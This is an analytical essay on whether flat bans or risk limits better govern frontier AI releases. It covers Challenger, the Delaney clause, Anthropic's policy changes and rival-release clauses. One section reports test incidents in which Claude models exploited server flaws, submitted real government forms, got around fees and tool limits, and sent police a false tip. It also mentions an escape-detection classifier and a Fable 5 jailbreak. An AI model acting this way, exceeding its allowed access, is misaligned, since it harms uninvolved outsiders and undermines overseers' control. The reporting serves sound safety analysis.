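A flat ban gives people under pressure fewer judgements to make. Under a risk limit, someone has to estimate the risk of each release, and a company that wants to release will welcome a low estimate. A ban only requires someone to establish whether the release belongs to the forbidden class. Defenders of bans, few of whom think anyone can reduce the risk from AI to zero, worry about who makes the estimates and about commercial pressure weakening a limit over the years.

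### Estimates by interested parties

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and warned that commercial incentives could make its harms worse. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) agreed with the warning but thought Amodei had missed its implication. If those incentives make companies careless, the public cannot count on those companies to "rein in the excesses of the AI industry." Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

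AI risk estimates are so loose that assessors may be able to get a dangerous model under a risk limit by choosing favorable assumptions. Suppose the staff who assess Heron, the invented hacking model, can find defensible assumptions for any figure within a factor of ten of the true risk. Under a limit of 0.2% a year, they could approve a model whose true risk is 2% a year. A ban on releasing any model that breaks into a defended network unaided doesn't depend on a probability estimate that they could adjust.

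Under a flat ban, a developer could still adjust its finding on whether the ban applies, which is the kind of distortion Karnofsky feared at Anthropic. But that finding is narrower than a risk estimate, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test behind it.

One way to reduce the conflict of interest is to let outsiders help set the limits. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) propose that governments, universities and civil society groups help set "intolerable risk" thresholds and check whether models have reached them. They write that "private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough,'" and point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products' safety. They also doubt that industry-wide bodies can fill this role, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies'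 funding.

Their proposal is less absolute than its name suggests, because a risk counts as intolerable only if the developer has not adequately reduced it. Somebody still has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate, so the proposal is closer to a capability threshold with required safeguards than to a flat ban. It would change who makes that judgement, which may matter more than the form of the rule. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a similar point about letting the government block releases in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland expects contested judgement calls and many problems, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

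### Lines that outsiders can check

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a company to game. He says that Anthropic, for example, already writes one document to satisfy California's law and another for its real decisions. A ban on a particular action leaves less to interpret. An auditor can check network logs to see whether a test system connected to the internet, but would struggle to determine whether a risk was "acceptable".

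Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, wants this kind of clarity across the industry. When AI companies announced temporary pauses last summer, he told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, presumably in part because inspectors can measure computing power but would have to argue about safety.

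A clear ban can still draw the line in the wrong place. If a ban covers only models that break into a defended network without help, a company could release one that is almost as dangerous but needs a person to press a key halfway through. Other bans are less clear than they look. "No model that gives significant help with a biological weapon" is no easier to apply than a risk limit, because staff can argue about what counts as "significant" just as long as they can argue about a probability.

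### How small exceptions add up

Suppose a company accepts each new release if it is no more than 25% riskier than the last one. No single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases a limit of 0.2% can grow to about 1.9%.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a real case of this kind in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint had stiffened in the cold.

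The engineers who designed the joint had not expected hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They ran tests, learned that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and concluded that the damage was within a safe margin. More flights came back with eroded rings, some with deeper damage and some with gas past the first ring. Each time, the engineers and managers found technical reasons to accept the new damage, and they judged the next flight against a record that included it.

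Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that people mostly followed the procedures and that each decision looked reasonable to those who made it. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. If she is right, honest staff may not be enough to keep a company's risk limit from loosening over time.

The Challenger disaster also counts against learning by release. Every safe landing seemed to confirm that the shuttle's O-rings could tolerate some erosion. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that erosion was a sign of a faulty design and could not be evidence of safety. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a series of jailbreaks that happened to cause no damage as proof that jailbreaks are harmless.

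A ban provides little more protection than a risk limit if the people in charge can waive it case by case. A rule against flying the space shuttle while gas could reach an O-ring would have grounded it in 1981. NASA did impose a formal launch constraint in 1985, after one O-ring had burned through, but a manager waived it before every subsequent flight, up to and including Challenger's last.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended not flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected that the data did not support that figure, and they had a point, because the engineers could not prove where the danger began. The engineers' own managers overruled them. If NASA had adopted the same rule a year earlier, the people who wanted to launch would have had to prove that it was safe.

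NASA could have stopped flying, without exception, over any unexpected mark on a short list of parts that had no backup and whose failure would destroy the vehicle. It had classified this joint as such a part in 1982. It could not have applied the same rule to all of the shuttle's thousands of parts.

A launch is also like publishing a model's weights in that nobody can take it back. Defenders of bans argue that a risk limit assumes a company can correct its mistakes, when some mistakes can't be corrected. This argument is strong for published weights, and economic models of irreversible choices support it as long as evidence can arrive without publication. It is much weaker for a limited release on the company's own servers. Banning both steps because one is irreversible gives up a good deal of evidence for little protection.

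### Did Anthropic break a promise?

A company can also abandon a commitment all at once. When Anthropic replaced its scaling policy in February 2026, most news coverage described the change as a retreat from its core safety promise. Whether the company broke a promise depends partly on whether one goes by the policy's text or by what employees told people.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2 also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the new version goes well beyond this. As he reads it, Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold first, unless other developers have explicitly committed to hold back.

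Anthropic's employees had described a much firmer commitment. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the person evidently had not read it. Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs the online forum LessWrong, heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

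Hubinger has since defended his reply, saying he had described where the lines were and had not promised that they would never move. He also accepts that people should now put less faith in the theory behind such policies. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026 and was looking for the firm commitments that would have the most leverage. Habryka answered that a company cannot find these by experiment, because a commitment it is only trying out is not firm.

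Habryka, as quoted by thezvi, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also said that "if you break promises you should be held accountable." He would like the company to stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause. But he thinks stopping because of the old policy would have been odd, and would have looked as if Anthropic had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

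The policy's wording arguably allowed the change, but senior employees encouraged people to rely on a stronger reading, and Anthropic benefited from the trust this earned. It therefore seems fair to say that Anthropic broke an assurance. Announcing the change in advance still seems better than quietly ignoring the policy later, and thezvi gives Anthropic credit for that.

The episode shows a weakness in any ban that a company imposes on itself. If a pause would cost the company $5 billion and breaking its word would cost $1 billion in lost trust, staff and customers, it will break its word. The ban holds only while obeying it costs less than $1 billion, so it fails when commercial pressure is strongest, which is when people most wanted it to hold.

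An outside penalty can raise that figure. Amodei compares independent monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators, but Karpf points out that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference to the company in the example, which could rewrite its framework first anyway.

thezvi now expects competition to serve as an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the risk. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself.

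### What happened to the Delaney clause

A ban written into law is much harder to drop, which can become a problem when the science changes. In 1958 the US Congress required companies to show that new food additives were safe before selling them. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a clause under which no additive counted as safe if tests found that it caused cancer in people or animals. The clause applied regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits.

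The clause suited the knowledge of the time. Scientists could not say what dose of a carcinogen was safe, so any limit would have been a guess, and manufacturers would have lobbied for a generous one. Under the clause, a company could not argue that people would eat too little of a carcinogen to be harmed, and it had no reason to develop an additive it knew to be carcinogenic. Deterring such additives may be the clause's main benefit, though nobody can count how many were never developed because of it.

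The clause's record on individual products is less impressive. In 1969 the government cited it when withdrawing cyclamate, a sweetener common in diet drinks, after a study in rats. Later reviews did not find that cyclamate itself causes cancer. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban on saccharin, then the only low-calorie sweetener on the US market. After public protests, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists eventually concluded that saccharin causes tumours in rats by a process that does not apply to people.

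Better chemical tests made the clause stricter, although its wording didn't change. In the 1950s laboratories could typically detect residues in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion, so substances that inspectors would once have recorded as absent were now detected and therefore illegal. The FDA tried to exempt trivial risks by approving two dyes for use in cosmetics and drugs, with estimated lifetime cancer risks of at most one in nine million and one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned the approvals because the matching clause for colourings allowed no exception, however small the risk.

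The clause had its oddest effects on pesticides. It applied to certain residues in processed food, while regulators weighed risks against benefits for residues in raw food. The US National Research Council called the result a paradox in *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), because regulators might have to refuse a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk even if it would replace a more dangerous one already in use. In 1992 another appeals court, in *Les v. Reilly*, stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from exempting pesticides with negligible risks.

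Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996. The new standard required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm for both raw and processed food. It was stricter in some respects, because regulators now had to add up a person's exposure from different sources and normally apply an extra tenfold safety margin to protect children. The clause still applies to food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA cited it when revoking approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food, although the agency said the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

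An AI rule that banned any model giving "any measurable help" with a weapon would work the same way. A trial with thirty participants might find nothing, while one with three thousand might find that the same model gave a 1% improvement. Whether the model was banned would then depend on the evaluators' budget, and a company that wanted to sell it would have a reason to run small trials. A ban on a stated level of ability avoids this, because a better test measures the ability more accurately without changing the threshold.

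### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic imposed its two recent bans on itself, and each has a condition for ending it. In October 2026, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension governs testing rather than release, but it works like a flat ban because it applies even to harmless tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by a single outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It found that case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and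 found no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to look for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

The cases that led to the October suspension were milder and more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

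- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a token or fee to reach data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used that flaw to finish the calculation. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

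The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic considers the impact of all the cases minimal. The case for a ban therefore rests on how long the company took to notice, rather than on the damage so far. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. A company that misses failures for ten weeks does not know how often they happen, so it cannot keep them below a limit. The people at risk, such as a murder victim's family or a university's technicians, had also never agreed to take part in a test.

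The ban deprives Anthropic of some realistic evidence. Search Engine Journal reports that the company has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Public tests of web searching normally run on the live internet, so Anthropic's results may no longer be comparable with those of other developers. More importantly, several of the faults appeared only because real websites are untidy. A local government's map sent working access tokens to every visitor's browser, and Mythos 5 used them. An engineer building an imitation website will include only the flaws they think of, and probably would not have thought of that one.

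Anthropic will restore access when it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. In tests, its new measures blocked every reported case, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the company already knew about those cases. If there were 20 of them, and they were a random sample of everything models might do, blocking them all would still be compatible with missing about 14% of future cases. They are not a random sample, so the true miss rate could be higher.

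Anthropic announced no change to web access in the products it sells, so a model that cannot visit a live website in a company test may still visit one for a customer. The suspension protects website owners from Anthropic's experiments, but it also makes the company's tests of a product already in use less realistic. Anthropic could recover some of that realism by testing on live sites with the owners' consent and a person watching. The suspension is still easy to defend as a short-term measure, because it stops a known kind of harm to outsiders and most of the work can continue offline.

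### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On 30 November Amodei announced a second ban. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures can keep up. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a narrower pause that covers only some frontier models, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also refers to some launches. Under any of these accounts, customers keep the models they already have, including recent updates to Mythos and Fable.

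A pause on general release does not by itself rule out a limited release, and internal use also continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Security and alignment work with the model can begin as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

The pause ends when Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach "a higher standard", in Business Today's words. No report gives a figure for that standard or names an outside body that would confirm it. Anthropic set more specific conditions for its own staff in an earlier slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had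 to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job.

Many reactions concerned a different measure that Amodei announced the same day, a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. These figures do not measure the effect of the release pause, which is meant to prevent misuse by customers.

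Amodei described the launch delays as costly, but investors do not seem to have been alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's share price is weak evidence of what a pause costs, because other news also moves markets. Still, the rise suggests that a company can sometimes announce a safety delay at little financial cost, at least while its existing models keep selling.

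In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full halt to AI development. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. The same doubt applies to the release pause, because the people who decide when the filters are good enough also want to sell the model.

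It is too early to say whether thezvi owes Anthropic the admission he promised. The pause had been public for less than a week by 5 December, and nobody outside the company knows how long it will last. The pause does count against the strongest form of his prediction, that the company would find a reason to go ahead almost whatever the risk. Anthropic's current policy did not require the pause and will not prevent the company from resuming too early.

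### When a ban is the better rule

Pressure to release can turn a useful risk limit into a harmful one. In the earlier trial example, one model in ten was hazardous, releasing a safe model gained 5, and releasing a hazardous one lost 100. Relying on a laboratory test that caught 80% of hazards was worth 2.5 per model. Suppose staff under pressure explain away half of the test's warnings. The process now catches only 40% of hazards and loses 1.5 per model. A ban is worth 0, so it is now the better rule, even though nine out of ten of the models it stops are safe.

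The size of the possible harm matters just as much. If a hazardous release would do ten times as much harm, the process would have to catch more than 95% of hazards to be better than a ban, and no AI company can show that its tests or trials catch rare catastrophes that reliably.

Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic meets every condition for a ban. The harm would be catastrophic and permanent, nobody can estimate its probability well, the developer may be under strong pressure to publish, and the developer would learn the most about the risk only if a pandemic happened. Giving Heron to fifty security teams meets perhaps one condition, that the probability of harm is hard to estimate. The company can end the teams' access, and three months of their work would improve its next decision. A risk limit with a cap on users is the better rule for that release,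 provided that the people who apply it do not depend on the launch.

Between these extremes, much depends on whether the ban has an exit condition, meaning a result that would lift it. Without one, evidence has no value for the release decision. The Delaney clause was close to this, because no finding about dose could make a carcinogen legal, and Congress took 38 years to change the rule for pesticides. With an exit condition, evidence can affect the decision, and researchers know which evidence to look for.

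The condition for lifting a ban must be one that the company can meet while the ban is in force. A ban that lasts "until experience shows that customers use the model safely" would be permanent, since customers cannot provide that experience without the model. A fixed end date is also flawed, because the ban ends even if no one has learned anything.

Anthropic could avoid both problems by setting a condition for ending its November pause. In its public test of February 2025, people found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of attacks. The company could run a similar public test with an unreleased model behind the new filters, and end the pause only after outsiders had spent 15,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak. Filters as weak as those of 2025 would have only about a 2% chance of passing. Anyone could check whether Anthropic had met the condition, though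 the test would not show how the filters cope with criminals who have months to work and don't want to report what they find.

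## Should a rival's release change what counts as acceptable risk?

While Anthropic holds back its newest models, other companies can keep releasing theirs. If a criminal whom Anthropic turns away gets the same help elsewhere, the pause costs Anthropic sales without protecting anyone. Companies that argue this way count only the marginal risk of their own model. Each can be right about its own model, even though their releases together produce a result that none of them would defend.

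### Two models and one criminal

Suppose Heron, the invented hacking model, has a competitor called Egret with the same abilities and equally good filters. If one company refuses a criminal, the criminal uses the other's model.

| Models on general sale | Chance of the $10 billion attack within a year |
|---|---|
| Heron and Egret | 0.5% |
| Heron only | 0.5% |
| Egret only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 0.1% |

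If only Heron's company or only Egret's withdrew its model, the chance of an attack would stay the same, but if both did, it would fall by 0.4 percentage points, avoiding $40 million a year in expected losses. Because each company's marginal risk is zero, a rule that counts only marginal risk holds neither company responsible for those losses.

The order of release matters too. If both companies limit marginal risk to 0.2 percentage points, neither may release first, because the first model would add 0.4 points. But if one company ignores its limit and releases, the other's model adds no risk and meets the limit. Once both models are out, the first adds no marginal risk either, so the rule gives no reason to withdraw it.

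The reasoning is sound when nobody can remove the alternative. If Egret's developer had published the model's weights, the two companies could not take Egret away from criminals even by acting together, and withholding Heron would mostly deprive honest users.

### The clauses that companies wrote

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed an exception of this kind in 2023, when it introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies. The exception would let a developer keep building stronger models if it thought other developers' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

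Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR, now expects that if a company used the exception, hardly anyone would be alarmed, and its competitors would learn that they can drop safety commitments that become inconvenient.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, which GovAI says was for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in version 2 broadened the exception to include ordinary competitors that had not yet passed a threshold but were expected to soon. GovAI notes that this footnote made all of Anthropic's safeguard commitments conditional in principle, and that using it would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small.

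OpenAI introduced its provision in April 2025. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision at the time.

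These conditions offer little protection in the two-model case. If Egret's company weakens its filters until they stop only half of harmful requests, criminals can use Egret, so weakening Heron's filters barely changes the overall risk. Heron's company could then go from stopping 97% of harmful requests to stopping 51% and still be more protective than its competitor, although its filters would miss about 16 times as many as before. Only the duty to admit the change publicly would do much to deter the company.

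OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and this does not require the public admission that the clause does.

Anthropic now defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems." Egret's risk, however, is avoidable if both companies act. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and promote regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on this argument. They can refuse,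 but the argument may be true when Anthropic is considered alone.

Separate commitments cover what Anthropic will do when it leads and when its competitors are careful.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| It clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes its lead is significant |
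| All competitors with such models, now or soon, have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Hacking ability alone would not qualify. Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when the two-model problem is worst. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

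Neither company appears to have invoked its clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI strengthened its protections when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's clause may not last, since the company was rewriting its framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

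### Does a lone pause help the least careful?

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic said in a June essay that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, but that a slowdown would need worldwide coordination so that the "least cautious" could not catch up. Karnofsky argues that a company in the lead is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop, because it would be giving up a winning position.

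The strength of this argument depends on the length of the pause. If a developer with a four-month lead pauses for two months, it is still ahead, but if it pauses for a year, it ends up eight months behind. Anthropic's promise to delay for as long as its lead is significant is consistent with this reasoning.

The argument also applies more to developing models than to releasing them. A company that declines to sell a model can still study it and train the next one. OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, but it is still competing. This one short delay does not show that a company could survive a pause of several years.

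Critics reply that any developer can use this argument, because even a company with very weak safeguards can usually point to someone who might do worse. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without copying its new reporting duties. It also thinks a costly pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current political climate, and no leading company has paused for long enough to show who is right.

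Heron's company could avoid some of this problem by promising to withdraw its model if Egret's company does the same. If Egret's company accepts, the risk falls by 0.4 points, and if it refuses, Heron's company has lost almost nothing. Each company would need a way to check that the other had complied. Anthropic's policy favours a more general solution, in which outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. A regulator that can restrict both models at once has no reason to treat either model's risk as unavoidable.

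### Alex Stamos and the case for Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not comparable models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

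The letter argued that other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. Stamos later reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters he had found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

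He told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates a flaw, and defenders use it to test their repairs. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes Anthropic's finding that weaker models could identify the same flaws, which supports part of his argument.

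David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, rejected this defence. He argued that the jailbreak was serious because it bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, providing a way to operate a cyberweapon (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). The National Security Agency also believed that users could remove Fable 5's guardrails (Wired, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

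The two sides were therefore assessing different things. Stamos was right that the jailbreak added little if it exposed only the ability to find and demonstrate known kinds of flaws, but the comparison with Kimi was irrelevant if the jailbreak could have exposed the autonomous attacks that he said only Mythos could carry out. The evidence published about Amazon's test favours Stamos, but the agency has not shown the basis for its broader warning.

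The government's selectiveness is harder to defend. Ten days after the order, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. One test does not prove that the two models are equally dangerous, but the order cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 and left OpenAI's model available.

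Even so, Stamos's argument mainly shows that restricting only one model was pointless. The government could also have restricted GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, which run on their developers' computers, though defenders would have lost even more. Being right about marginal risk also doesn't settle what a company should do while officials disagree. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi saw no real jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down.

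### The floor set by open-weight models

AI Central's *Investor and Informant* (2026) reports that within a day of the order against Fable 5, the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7-Code as open-weight models, which no government order can recall. If an attacker can already get a given kind of help from the best open-weight model, withholding that help in other models does little to reduce the risk.

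The risk already present from published models differs from one ability to another. A published model that finds security flaws as well as Fable 5 does not make it harmless to release one that carries out whole attacks on its own. Attackers also need hardware and skill to run a published model, so a commercial product that makes the same work easier can still add risk.

Leading companies also help make their rivals' models more capable. Competitors can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. AI Central says several leading Chinese developers relied heavily on Claude's answers in this way. If so, a company that releases a model widely may help spread abilities that it later cites as part of an unavoidable baseline.

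A lag of a few months before open-weight models catch up can still be valuable. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a "limited window" for repairs before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. Suppose criminals have nothing like Heron today, but in six months someone will publish an equally capable model without filters. Heron's analysts estimated the risk from unfiltered general access at 4% a year, so the risk in the second half of the year would be 2%. If defenders spend the first half using Heron to repair half the flaws that attackers would exploit, the risk falls to 1%.

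| Heron's first six months | Risk in first half | Risk in second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Fifty security teams | 0.025% | 1% | 1.025% |
| General release with filters | 0.25% | 1% | 1.25% |

Most of the gain comes from the repairs. Withholding Heron from everyone would waste the time before the rival's release, while the limited release gives defenders a head start. General release might reach more defenders, and it would be the safest option if they then repaired more than about 61% of the flaws instead of half.

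A baseline that rises with every release can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk, ten releases can add a full point without any company exceeding its limit. A fixed baseline prevents this. In its threshold for new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic suggests comparing what a team could do with the model's help to what it could do using only the best AI of 2023.

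### Does the same reasoning apply to limited releases?

A competitor's limited release should count for very little in the baseline. If only fifty vetted teams can use Egret, a criminal turned away by Heron's company cannot simply switch to it, so putting Heron on general sale would add almost the full 0.4 points. OpenAI's clause can apply even when another company has only developed a dangerous model, but in that case the clause's condition on overall risk should prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards much.

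A company also needs marginal reasoning less to justify its own limited release. Heron's release to fifty teams already meets the limit on absolute risk, so the company doesn't have to subtract the risk that competitors already create.

Limited releases probably also add less to competition, because they take fewer customers from other companies and give those companies fewer of the model's answers to copy. They can still prompt competitors to respond. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though it may have planned the update anyway.

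The argument against pausing unilaterally is a poor reason to skip a limited release and go straight to a general one. A company that starts with vetted users can still develop its models, do safety research and earn some revenue. It can also hold back only the most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra.
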